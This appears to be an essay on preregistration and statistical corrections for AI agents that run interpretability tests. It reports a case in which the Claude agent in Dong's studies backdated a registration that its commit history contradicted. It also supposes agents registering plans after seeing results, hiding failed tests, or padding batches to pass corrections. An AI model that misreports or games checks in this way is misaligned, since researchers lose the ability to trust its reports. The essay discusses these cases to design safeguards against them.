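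The researchers tested this on two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. In the other, models judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of days from a food diary. They tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A configuration that produced a false effect on one model failed to produce one on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In the run the researchers had themselves registered beforehand, this happened in six of seven cases.

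Chance could account for most of the diary figure. A configuration counted as successful if the model picked the second day in at least 53% of pairs, and a model guessing at random would do that about 31% of the time. About 69% of chance successes would therefore disappear on a fresh attempt, close to the 73% observed. For the reviews, a configuration that had worked on one model worked on the next 26% of the time, while only about 12% of all valid runs produced a false effect, so the configurations did partly transfer. The protocol prevents the search by requiring a commitment in advance. The better argument for it is that four of the six models released after the registration could still be fooled by at least one configuration, so waiting for a newer model would not have helped a reader.

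Testing registered predictions on the next model suits claims about model families or interpretability methods. It is a poor test of a claim about one model's internals, because a feature such as 26371 has no exact counterpart in the next model. Predictions about a single model have to be tested on new prompts, written after the predictions are registered.

None of these devices shows what the agent knew when it filed the plan. If the activations are already stored, an agent can run the whole test in seconds and register the prediction afterwards. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to confirm that they have not begun collecting data, but Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie. An agent may also remember a published answer, as Claude did with the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, so a prediction registered before the experiment may still come from knowing the result.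 Testing on new prompt templates solves the first problem, because the agent's work on the old activations then counts only as exploration, but the agent may still remember the published answer.

### Thousands of predictions and only the successes reported

Suppose the hundred agents from the earlier example register all 16,040 of their predictions, each with an accurate date, and then test them at the 0.05 level. On average, 832 predictions succeed and 800 of those are false, the same as without registration. Registering a prediction doesn't change the result of a test that the agent would have run the same way anyway.

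The registry does show that the agents made 16,040 predictions. If every null hypothesis were true, 802 of them would succeed on average, so a reader who knows the total can see that 832 successes are barely more than chance would give. A reader can't make that comparison if the agents publish only the 832 plans that worked.

The agents could instead search first, then register only their 832 candidates for a test on new prompts. By the earlier calculation, about 66 would pass, and 26 of those would be real effects. Chance alone would produce at most about 42 passes on average, so a reader can tell that some of the 66 are real. This works only if the 766 plans that failed also stay on the record.

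Registering several plans for the same claim causes the same problem. An agent that registers 20 independent versions of a test will probably see at least one succeed even when there is no effect. Thomas and colleagues note that the registration website AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and that OSF, another such site, makes registrations public after an embargo. Agents can easily reword a plan, so I doubt a duplicate filter would stop them.

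Hashes have a similar weakness, because a hash proves that a plan existed but not that it was the only one. A shared log can fix this by numbering each plan when an agent files it and counting any plan that has no result by its deadline as a failure. The holder of the sealed prompts is well placed to keep the log, since no agent can get a test without filing a plan.

### Studies that an AI agent registered and ran

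*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) gives a detailed record of preregistration by an agent. Under Dong's direction, Anthropic's Claude designed, ran, analysed and wrote up studies of how well language models find faults in code, results and data. Each study's registration fixed the population, hypotheses, main outcome, intervals, budget, stopping rule and "kill conditions" (results that would count against a hypothesis) before the first model call.

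Five hypotheses failed under the conditions registered for them. In one study, a curve would count as flat only if an eighth reading of the same code raised the share of faulty programs flagged by less than 1.0 percentage point. The increase was 1.93 points, so the paper reports diminishing returns and no ceiling. In another, a final run had to reproduce six earlier reversals. It reproduced five, and Dong closed the study without a quotable result.

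Two analyses were not registered in advance. One re-graded stored findings under new decision rules and was never registered. It needed no new model calls, so a rule requiring registration before the first call didn't cover it. Agents that share stored activations would often run into the same gap. The other analysis was registered a day after the agent had computed and committed the result, in a document that claimed the registration came first. The commit history contradicted that claim, and Dong has withdrawn the document.

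Changes to a plan went into numbered amendments. In the studies of general code, the agent committed each amendment before the step it governed. In the science studies, the agent committed one amendment together with the rebuilt test items it governed, and another after two pilot readings that it covered. Dong lists both as errata. A late amendment may do no more than repair a broken instrument, but readers then have to judge whether the pilot result influenced it.

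Registration also preserved a poor choice of test. In Dong's study, adding a missing rule to a program's specification raised the number of correctly diagnosed faults from 0 to 9 out of 32. This met the registered criterion, a confidence interval that excluded zero, with an interval of 7.7 to 51.4 percentage points. But the nine successes came from only five programming problems, and a test that accounts for this gives a p-value of 0.0625. Dong reports both results and treats the second as more informative.

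Outsiders can't yet check the dates, because the repository will come out only with a later version of the paper. No human rated anything in the studies, and the model that reviewed every report was also one of the auditors under study.

### Two failed predictions about small transformers

In a smaller case from May 2026, a researcher tested the hypothesis that a model's residual stream contains a piece of information if and only if the model needs it to predict the next token. The researcher trained small transformers (the usual architecture of language models) on seven kinds of sequence, including Othello moves, Bach's music, paths through mazes and web-server logs. For the mazes and the logs, the researcher committed numerical predictions to a public repository before training the models.

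The next step in a maze depends on the current cell and the goal, not on where the path began. The researcher therefore registered a prediction that a probe for the starting cell would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained model than on an untrained one. The probe scored 0.20 on the trained model and 0.05 on the untrained one, a difference of 0.15. The researcher then weakened the hypothesis, proposing that attention also copies early tokens forward whether or not they are useful.

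The researcher tested this revision on the logs with two predictions. The first was that a probe would be able to read the size category of the first request, and it could, with an advantage of 0.17 over the untrained model. The second was that a probe would not be able to read a running count of large responses, but the advantage there was 0.29, or 0.22 with a control for position that the researcher devised after seeing the result.

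Without the 0.10 threshold, the researcher could easily have described the maze result as a weak trace and kept the original hypothesis. The surviving idea about copying is modest, and the researcher gave it only about a 40% chance of passing the next serious test. The models had at most 13 million parameters, so the case is better evidence about registering predictions than about large language models.

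### Registered Reports and ordinary papers

Psychologists have used preregistration long enough to compare results. In its strictest form, the Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone collects data. Authors can then make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval. *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and over 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

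In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. Results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. They think less publication bias and fewer false positives in the Registered Reports plausibly explain part of the difference.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of registering a plan. Registered Reports also guarantee publication, so failed predictions are published too, and reviewers improve the plan before the study begins. Van den Akker and colleagues add that the ordinary papers were a random sample found by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis", that they weren't matched to the Registered Reports by topic, and that partial support counted as positive. Researchers may also choose Registered Reports for predictions they doubt.

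Their own study left out Registered Reports and matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 non-preregistered studies on related topics. The average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the non-preregistered ones. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and more often included an advance calculation of the sample size needed.

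This comparison also has problems. For preregistered studies, the researchers counted results that matched a registered hypothesis, but for the others they counted nearly every result not labelled as a check or exploratory. Their 99% confidence interval is also wide enough to include a fall from 68% to about 55%. Still, the contrast between the two studies suggests much of the benefit of Registered Reports may come from publishing every result, which a dated plan alone does not ensure.

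### Weak theories and slower exploration

Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, object that preregistration doesn't address the main problem. They argue that how much a test can reveal depends on how well the statistical model represents the theory, and that filing a plan improves neither. They also see little reason to expect a plan to lead researchers to better theories. Lakens (2025) quotes them as arguing that statistical problems become irrelevant because "theories, not random selection, dictate what comparisons are necessary".

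The first part of this objection applies to interpretability. An agent could fix every detail of a test and register the prediction that a probe will predict sentiment from BERT's activations better than chance. The prediction would succeed, but it would also succeed on a network with random weights. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* similarly calls such reforms necessary but insufficient, since a field's many replicable findings may still not add up to cumulative knowledge. Even a reply to Szollosi and colleagues on the website of Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet grants that applied work is only as good as the theories behind it.

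The second part is much weaker here. No current theory predicts which of 32,768 features should track sentiment, so the comparisons come from the search, and the statistical problems remain. Defenders of preregistration also claim less than the objection implies. In *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, Nosek, Beck and colleagues argue that preregistration separates planned from unplanned work and reduces flexibility that researchers don't notice. A clear record of a theory's failures is useful even when the theory is poor, as it was for the maze prediction.

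Another complaint is that registration slows exploration. *Don't Interfere with my Art* reports a debate at a psychology conference where some speakers said that exploratory model building would gain little from it. Vaccaro replies that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the work as exploratory. Some evidence suggests that registration doesn't make papers dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers and rated them equally novel and creative, but rated the Registered Reports as more rigorous. Ratings of published papers can't show which ideas people abandoned because a plan was too much work, though. Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) sum up the trade-off in the subtitle of *A survey on how preregistration affects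 the research workflow* as "better science but more work".

Writing a plan takes an agent almost no time, but Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in preregistration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. They argue that it works for traditional experiments because high fixed costs already discourage researchers from trying many versions. Vaccaro answers that low cost is the reason to register, because nothing else limits the search. Agents can still explore the discovery prompts without registering anything, and register a prediction only when they ask for sealed prompts.

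## Corrections for a fixed batch of tests

An agent that has registered a batch of tests and run them all still needs a rule for which results to report. A correction replaces the 0.05 significance level with stricter thresholds that depend on the number of tests. The four standard procedures need the complete list of p-values, so they suit a fixed batch. A batch that keeps growing needs other tools, such as e-values.

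### Four procedures on ten p-values

Suppose an agent tests ten features for an association with sentiment and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The last four columns give each procedure's threshold at each rank.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
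| 3 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| **Features that pass** | 7 uncorrected | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

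The **Bonferroni correction** divides 0.05 by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result, which is 0.005 for ten tests. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% regardless of how the tests depend on each other, because the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the individual tests' chances.

**Holm** gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and is never stricter. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it stops at the third feature, since 0.009 is above 0.05/8. The later thresholds can be looser because if the first feature is a real effect, at most nine true null hypotheses remain. If it isn't, the family already contains an error, and further errors don't change this error rate.

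**Benjamini–Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. It starts from the largest p-value and moves up the table until one is at or below its threshold, which is 0.05 times its rank divided by ten. That feature and all those with smaller p-values pass. With a cutoff of 0.021, the agent should expect at most 10 × 0.021 = 0.21 false positives, which is 4.2% of the five features that pass. A cutoff of 0.034 would allow 0.34 among six, or 5.7%, which is over the 5% target. A feature can pass even if its p-value is above its own threshold. If the seventh p-value were 0.035 instead of 0.048, all seven would pass, including the sixth, whose threshold is 0.03.

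**Benjamini–Yekutieli** divides the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For ten tests this sum is 2.93. The procedure controls the FDR however the tests depend on one another, whereas the proof for Benjamini–Hochberg requires independent tests or a certain form of positive dependence.

The choice of procedure can decide whether a researcher reports an important result. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial that compared two heart-attack treatments on 15 measures. The p-value for lower mortality was 0.0095, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 but below the threshold of 0.013 that their own procedure set for a p-value of that rank.

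### What correction costs at 32,768 features

For all 32,768 features of Enkhbayar's autoencoder, the Bonferroni threshold falls to about 0.0000015, and the Benjamini–Yekutieli penalty grows to about 11. In the hypothetical screen from earlier, 300 features really tracked the label and each uncorrected test had 80% power. If the tests are independent, the four procedures would give roughly these results:

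| Procedure | Real features found, of 300 | False positives | Real, with four times the prompts | False, with four times the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 1,623 | 300 | 1,623 |
| Bonferroni or Holm | 7 | 0.05 | 236 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 32 | 1.6 | 295 | 15 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 6 | 0.03 | 279 | 1.3 |

With the original number of prompts, Benjamini–Hochberg misses almost nine in ten of the real features and Bonferroni misses nearly all of them, so a short list of discoveries is not evidence that the other features are irrelevant. Most of the loss comes from having too few prompts, which is usually easy to fix in interpretability.

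Benjamini–Yekutieli finds slightly fewer real features than Bonferroni in the small sample and clearly more in the large one. Its threshold is stricter than Bonferroni's for the ten smallest p-values and looser from the eleventh on, so it does better when there is a lot to find.

### Tests that share the same activations

The autoencoder computes all 32,768 features from the same 512 numbers, which forces many of them to overlap. The tests also use the same sentences and labels. If the positive reviews in a sample happen to be longer than the negative ones, every feature that responds to length will look associated with sentiment. In *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) uses autoencoder features to analyse text for economics research and assumes that any of these tests may depend on any other in a complicated way.

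Dependence between tests affects each procedure differently, as an extreme case shows. Suppose all 32,768 features are copies of one feature that is unrelated to the label, so every test gives the same p-value. Bonferroni makes an error only if that p-value is below 0.0000015, which is far stricter than the 5% error rate the researcher asked for. Benjamini–Hochberg reports no features in 95% of samples and all 32,768 in the other 5%, so its FDR is exactly 5%, but whenever it reports anything, it reports 32,768 false discoveries. Benjamini–Yekutieli also reports either none or all of the features, but it reports them all in only about 0.5% of samples.

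Independence between tests barely loosens the Bonferroni threshold. With ten independent tests, the exact threshold for a 5% family-wise error rate is 0.0051 instead of 0.005. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* explains that rare independent events almost never coincide, so the sum of their probabilities is very close to the probability that at least one occurs. A correction can be much more lenient only if false positives tend to occur together.

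The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee may also not hold at all, because its proof assumes positive dependence. Roughly, this means that a small p-value for one true null hypothesis never makes the other p-values tend to be larger. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proved that this condition is enough for the guarantee. The condition often fails for two-sided tests, which count a difference in either direction. Screens of features usually need two-sided tests, since nobody knows in advance whether a feature marks positive or negative reviews.

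Benjamini–Hochberg can fail to control the FDR for correlated two-sided tests, even when the test statistics are normally distributed. Statisticians had believed otherwise for about twenty years until *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) presented a counterexample, which the language model GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. At a target of 1%, the FDR in the counterexample is above 1.04%. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) showed that the excess can be larger. At a target of 5%, the worst-case FDR is at least 1.26 times the target for two-sided tests and at least 1.62 times for one-sided tests, and the ratio grows without limit as the target shrinks.

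These worst cases require an unusual arrangement. In Dobriban's example, a hidden factor pushes the true null hypotheses and the real effects in opposite directions, and all of the excess comes from the most extreme 6% of the factor's values. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure* (Shang and Guo, 2026) proves that the excess stays bounded however many tests there are, if correlations fade fast enough with the distance between tests. This assumption is natural for positions along a chromosome, but autoencoder features are numbered arbitrarily, so the result is hard to apply to them.

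### When the average hides the bad lists

Variation between datasets is probably a bigger practical problem than a slightly high average. *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not* (Sun, 2026) examines this variation in 1,000 datasets that combined artificial effects with real noise from measurements of 10,000 genes. An average of 8.0% of the discoveries were false, within the 10% target, but the standard deviation across datasets was 12.8 percentage points. In the fifth of datasets with the highest share of false discoveries, the average was 27%.

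Correlated noise has this effect because it can stretch the whole distribution of test statistics. In an unlucky dataset, thousands of irrelevant features look slightly more extreme than they should, and many cross the threshold together. In a well-known leukaemia dataset, Benjamini–Hochberg at a 10% target gives 1,579 discoveries among 7,128 genes. Sun estimated the stretching in this dataset and put the share of false discoveries at 54%. The estimation method tends to overestimate that share, but even half of it would be far above the target.

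Kluger and Owen (2021), in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion*, call this behaviour "bursty" and work out when to expect it. In their simulations with about 22,000 tests, the share of discoveries that were false usually stayed close to the target even when tests were correlated at 0.5 within separate blocks of 100. The bursts came from strong correlations across the whole set of tests, and they are worst when real effects are rare.

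Near-duplicate features in an autoencoder resemble the small blocks, so they are probably fairly harmless. A property of the sentences, such as length, is much more dangerous if it affects thousands of features. Kluger and Owen suggest estimating such common factors and removing them before testing. In a sentiment screen, that could mean comparing positive reviews only with negative reviews of similar length.

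### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test can measure the dependence instead of guarding against the worst case. For a screen of 32,768 features, it works as follows:

1. For each feature, compute the difference in mean activation between positive and negative reviews, divided by its standard error.
2. Shuffle the labels among the reviews, without touching the activations.
3. Recompute all 32,768 statistics and record only the largest, ignoring signs.
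4. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times.
5. Pass every feature whose real statistic exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

Shuffling the labels breaks any link between features and labels, but each review keeps its full set of activations, so features that were active together still are. The recorded maxima therefore show how large the largest statistic among these particular features gets by chance. If all 32,768 features were copies of one feature, the largest statistic would equal any single one, and the test would correctly use a threshold equivalent to 0.05.

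Recording the maximum also takes far fewer shuffles than applying Bonferroni to each feature's own p-value, because the 95th percentile of the maxima is quite stable after 10,000 shuffles. On 4,096 sentences, those shuffles take about 1.3 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

The textbook chapter *Multiple testing* recommends a refined version of this method for highly related outcomes, and Carlson uses resampling for the same reason. But resampling doesn't always find more significant results than a simpler procedure. Benjamini and Yekutieli describe a study of mice in which resampling found three of six comparisons significant, and Holm's procedure would have found the same number.

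Shuffling the labels is valid only if every order was equally likely. If a researcher wrote 500 prompts from ten templates, five positive and five negative, all prompts from the same template share a label, so labels can only be shuffled between whole templates. There are 252 ways to do that, so no two-sided p-value can be lower than about 0.008, which is another reason to use many templates.

### Knockoffs and the 129 sentiment features

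Enkhbayar's screen of the 512 most active Pythia-70M features uses knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features, to control the FDR without p-values. The method generates each copy without using the sentiment labels and gives it the original's correlations with the other features.

Enkhbayar then trained one classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 columns, originals and knockoffs together. Each feature's score is the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its copy, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method picks the lowest cut-off $t$ that satisfies

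$$\frac{1 + \#\{\text{scores} \le -t\}}{\#\{\text{scores} \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

In this study the cut-off was 0.158, and 129 features scored at least that high. For the ratio to be at most 0.1, no more than 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower. Because the formula adds 1, at a 10% target the method selects either no features or at least ten, so it suits a broad screen better than a search for one or two features.

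The idea fits interpretability well, because the copies imitate the dependence between features. The study itself has several weak points.

**Preselected features.** Estimating the correlations reliably requires more sentences than features, and Enkhbayar had 4,096 sentences. The study therefore excluded 32,256 features, 98% of the autoencoder. Choosing features by activity doesn't bias the error rate, because it ignores the labels, but it can easily exclude rare features that track sentiment well.

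**A Gaussian approximation.** The guarantee requires the knockoffs to match the full joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar matched only their averages and correlations, as if the activations followed a Gaussian distribution. Feature 26371 is exactly zero on about 95% of the sentences, while its knockoff contains random noise and almost never is. The abstract mentions this approximation, but the paper also claims that the guarantee doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution. The real error rate may still be close to 10%. Running the whole procedure repeatedly on shuffled labels would be one way to check, since it should then report one or more features in at most 10% of runs.

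Knockoffs are random, and Enkhbayar generated only one set. The weakest selected feature scored 0.158 and the strongest unselected one 0.157, so a second set would probably change which features are selected.

**Unselected features may not be noise.** The method doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the 512 features represent noise or spurious correlations. Its null hypothesis is that a feature adds nothing once the other 511 are known, so two near-duplicates that both track sentiment can each look redundant. A weak but real feature can also miss the cut-off, just as most real features failed the corrections in the hypothetical screen.

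Enkhbayar also points to a 5.4-fold difference between the average score of selected features and the average absolute score of unselected ones. Much of that difference comes from sorting the features by score and then comparing the two groups. Pure noise from a normal distribution, split in the same proportion, would give a ratio of about 2. The paper calls the features with the most negative scores "actively misleading", but under the method's assumptions, about half of all irrelevant features should score below zero. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the sentences it was trained on. Testing the 129 features on new reviews would be the most useful next step.

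### The case against correcting

Some researchers think corrections do more harm than good. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argued that reducing false positives makes researchers miss more real effects, an objection that *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) calls the clearest. Rothman also argued that routine correction treats chance as the default explanation for everything, while empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws that people can discover by observation.

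The point about missed effects is right, as the hypothetical screen shows. The argument about chance is less convincing for an autoencoder. A language model can be entirely regular even when most of the autoencoder's 32,768 features have nothing to do with film reviews. In that case, chance is the best first explanation for a feature that barely passes.

*What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* argues that the meaning of a finding should not depend on how many other tests someone ran. It also argues that the method addresses only whether all the null hypotheses are true together, which rarely interests anyone, and compares this to telling a doctor who ordered 20 laboratory tests that some were abnormal without saying which. Frane replies that this describes a single overall test, whereas Bonferroni supports a separate statement about each hypothesis, even when only some of the null hypotheses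 are true. The first objection is close to Rubin's, and likewise has little force for features selected by a search.

Researchers can defend uncorrected exploration more practically by saying that they can confirm the results later. In the hypothetical screen, an agent could take all 1,863 features that pass at 0.05, test them again on an equal number of new prompts, and apply Benjamini–Hochberg to the new results. It would find about 103 real features and 5 false ones, many more than the 32 it would get by correcting the first search alone. If it had instead used both sets of prompts in a single corrected search, it would have found about 191. Separate confirmation is worth that loss when the agent made choices after seeing the first results, because pooling the prompts would not protect against those choices.

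### Multilevel models

*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) proposes replacing corrections with a multilevel model, which estimates all the effects together. The model treats the effects as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the average, more strongly when the estimate is noisy or the effects seem similar. Corrections leave the estimates unchanged and only raise the standard of evidence.

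If the true effects have a standard deviation of $\sigma_\theta$ and each estimate has a standard error of $\sigma_y$, the z-statistic for the difference between two effects shrinks by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_y^2/\sigma_\theta^2}}$$

The factor is close to 1 when the effects differ from one another by far more than the noise, in which case the model barely changes the estimates, and close to 0 when noise dominates.

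Gelman and colleagues tested the multilevel model in simulations based on coaching for a school exam in eight schools. When differences between schools were small, 7% of the ordinary comparisons were significant, but only 63% of those had the right sign. With the multilevel model, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right sign. The model also reduces the winner's curse. In the original data, it lowered the estimate for the school with the largest effect from 28 points to 11.

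This would work well for comparing one feature's effect across prompt templates or related models, where the effects are probably similar. A simple version would fail in a screen of a whole autoencoder, because a normal distribution poorly describes 300 real effects among 32,468 zeros. Since the effects are tiny on average, the model would shrink every estimate so strongly that a feature would need to be about 7.6 standard errors from zero to count as significant. The 300 real effects average 2.8 standard errors, so the model would find almost none of them.

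A better model would assume that most effects are near zero and a few are large. The researcher would then have to choose the shape of the distribution of effects, and the results could depend heavily on that choice. Gelman and colleagues themselves say that FDR methods may make particular sense in fields such as genetics, where researchers expect some real effects among a vast number of zeros. A screen of autoencoder features has the same structure.

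### Errors that no correction can repair

A correction adjusts the threshold for whatever null hypothesis the researcher chose, so it can't turn an association into evidence of a cause, as the GPT-2 feature for "the keys" showed.

Corrections also depend on counting every test that was run. Suppose the agent with ten p-values had run ten more tests, all with p-values above 0.05, and left them out. Benjamini–Hochberg on the full list of 20 would pass two features instead of five. With thirty more tests, it would pass only one. A reader who saw only the ten reported p-values could not tell that any were missing.

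An agent can also distort the result by adding tests. If it added 90 well-known associations with p-values close to zero to the same batch, all seven features with p-values below 0.05 would pass, as if there had been no correction. The FDR of the whole list of 97 would still be under control, but that would give little assurance about the seven new claims. A reader therefore needs to know how the agent chose the tests in the batch as well as how many there were.

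## Corrections for tests that arrive over time from many agents

Agents that share a model's activations rarely run all their tests in one batch, and nobody knows in advance how many tests there will be. Benjamini–Hochberg needs the whole list of p-values, so someone would have to rerun it after every new test, and earlier verdicts would change. In the example of ten features, adding ten tests that find nothing would remove three of the five findings, and other agents may already have built on them. When tests keep arriving, a correction has to set each test's threshold using only what has happened so far and leave earlier decisions unchanged, which statisticians call online testing.

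### Reusing an open dataset

Human researchers already face this problem with open datasets. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (Thompson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A researcher runs two tests and gets p-values of 0.001 and 0.04. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.025, so only the first result passes. If the researcher runs only the first test and a stranger later runs the second on the same data, each corrects for a single test and both results pass. Neither the delay nor the change of person justifies the difference, because researchers could then avoid corrections by waiting between tests or handing them out to other people.

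Thompson and colleagues used brain scans from the Human Connectome Project to test whether 68 measures of cortical thickness predicted each of 182 measures of behaviour and psychology, a total of 12,376 tests. Correcting for all the tests together gave two findings with either Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg. When they treated each of the 182 measures as a separate study and corrected only for its own 68 tests, they got 30 findings with Bonferroni and 44 with Benjamini–Hochberg. Nobody knows which of the extra findings are real, but the researchers think most are false positives.

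They compared three rules for later users of a dataset, all named after alpha, the significance level.

| Rule | Threshold for each test | Stable error rate | No penalty for sharing data | Open access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-spending | Half of what remains of a fixed total of 0.05 | Yes | No | No |
| Alpha-investing | Based on half of a budget that grows with each discovery | Yes | Yes | No |
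| Alpha-debt | 0.05 divided by the number of tests so far | No | Yes | Yes |

Alpha-spending tests the first hypothesis at a threshold of 0.025 and the tenth at about 0.00005. It penalises sharing because the researchers who collected the data have to use a stricter threshold themselves to leave any error budget for others. Under both alpha-spending and alpha-investing, one careless test uses up budget that others need, so the data's owners have a reason to restrict access. Alpha-debt avoids both problems, but earlier results keep their lenient thresholds and false positives slowly accumulate. With no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive under alpha-debt is 23% after 100 independent tests and 39% after 10,000.

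When the 182 studies of the brain data came in random order, alpha-debt produced 2.8 findings on average, alpha-investing 0.5 and alpha-spending 0.3. The last two therefore usually missed both findings that survived a full correction. They did much better when the promising studies came early, with 3.5 and 2.6 findings. They are weak partly because each test uses half the remaining budget, so the first two tests use 75% of it. A slower schedule would leave more for later tests.

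The case for alpha-debt is weaker for agents than for scientists, because an organisation that runs all the agents can make them share a budget. One reviewer of the study objected that these rules make a good idea harder to confirm if it is tested late. This is a serious problem for a fixed set of brain scans, but less so when an agent can write more prompts. Under alpha-debt, the thousandth test has a threshold of 0.00005, but it needs only about three times as many prompts as a test at 0.05 for the same 80% power.

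### A budget that discoveries refill

Alpha-investing was the first of a family of online methods that aim at the false discovery rate (FDR). As Robertson and colleagues explain, each new discovery lengthens the list, so the list can contain more false discoveries without exceeding the target share. For a 5% target, one version keeps to the rule

$$\frac{\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\dots+\alpha_t}{\max(R_t,1)}\le 0.05$$

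where $\alpha_i$ is the threshold of the $i$-th test and $R_t$ is the number of discoveries after $t$ tests. A true null hypothesis tested at 0.005 passes 0.5% of the time, so the sum of the thresholds is a cautious estimate of the number of false discoveries.

Suppose the budget starts at 0.05, every test uses a tenth of what remains, and every discovery after the first adds 0.05. The first adds nothing because the starting budget already allows for one discovery. If the ten p-values from the earlier example arrive from smallest to largest, the first six tests go like this:

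| Test | p-value | Budget before | Threshold | Discovery | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0500 | 0.0050 | Yes | 0.0450 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.0450 | 0.0045 | Yes | 0.0905 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.0905 | 0.00905 | Yes | 0.1315 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.1315 | 0.0131 | Yes | 0.1683 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.1683 | 0.0168 | No | 0.1515 |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.1515 | 0.0151 | No | 0.1363 |

None of the last four tests passes, so there are four discoveries in total. If the same p-values arrive in the opposite order, the budget shrinks over nine failures and only the last test passes, at a threshold of 0.0019. Benjamini–Hochberg makes five discoveries in any order, but it needs all ten results first.

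Robertson and colleagues describe two ways such a budget can go wrong. "Alpha-death" occurs when a long run of true null hypotheses drives the threshold close to zero. In the example, a hundred tests without a discovery would reduce it to about 0.0000001. This could easily happen in the hypothetical screen where only 300 of 32,768 features were real, although lowering the threshold more slowly would help. "Piggybacking" occurs when many early successes make later thresholds lenient. An agent could cause it deliberately by testing well-known associations first, much as it could pad a fixed batch. One proposed remedy gives discoveries less weight as they age.

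In the review's simulations of independent tests, uncorrected testing had an FDR of up to 65% when 1% of the hypotheses were real effects, while the online methods stayed below 5%. The online methods work best with over a thousand tests. On 172,328 p-values from a mouse genetics database, they yielded two to three times as many significant effects of genotype as the database's usual fixed threshold of 0.0001. But those p-values depended on one another, and most of these methods have been proved to strictly control the FDR only when the tests are independent.

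### Overlapping tests by different teams

Agents don't wait for one another to finish, so a new test often starts while others are still running. Setting its threshold from the finished tests alone can allow too many false positives. If a hundred agents start together under the rule above, no test has finished, so each gets a threshold of 0.005. With no real effects, they would produce half a false positive on average, ten times the budget. Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan (2020), in *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses*, simulated a similar shortcut and found that it met a 5% target only when at least 40% of the tested hypotheses were real effects.

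They solve this by giving each test a conflict set, which contains the earlier tests that are still running when it starts and those whose results might be related to it, for instance because they used the same data. The method deducts every test in the conflict set from the budget immediately, but adds nothing back for a discovery until the test that made it leaves the set. In effect, it assumes that none of the conflicting tests will make a discovery. The hundred agents would then get thresholds of 0.005, 0.0045, 0.00405 and so on, down to about 0.00000015, with a total below 0.05.

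Two agents might use the same prompts to test whether a feature raises or lowers a sentiment score. Once the first result is known, the second test is more or less likely to pass by chance than its threshold implies. Setting the second threshold without using the first result, even if the first test has finished, avoids this problem.

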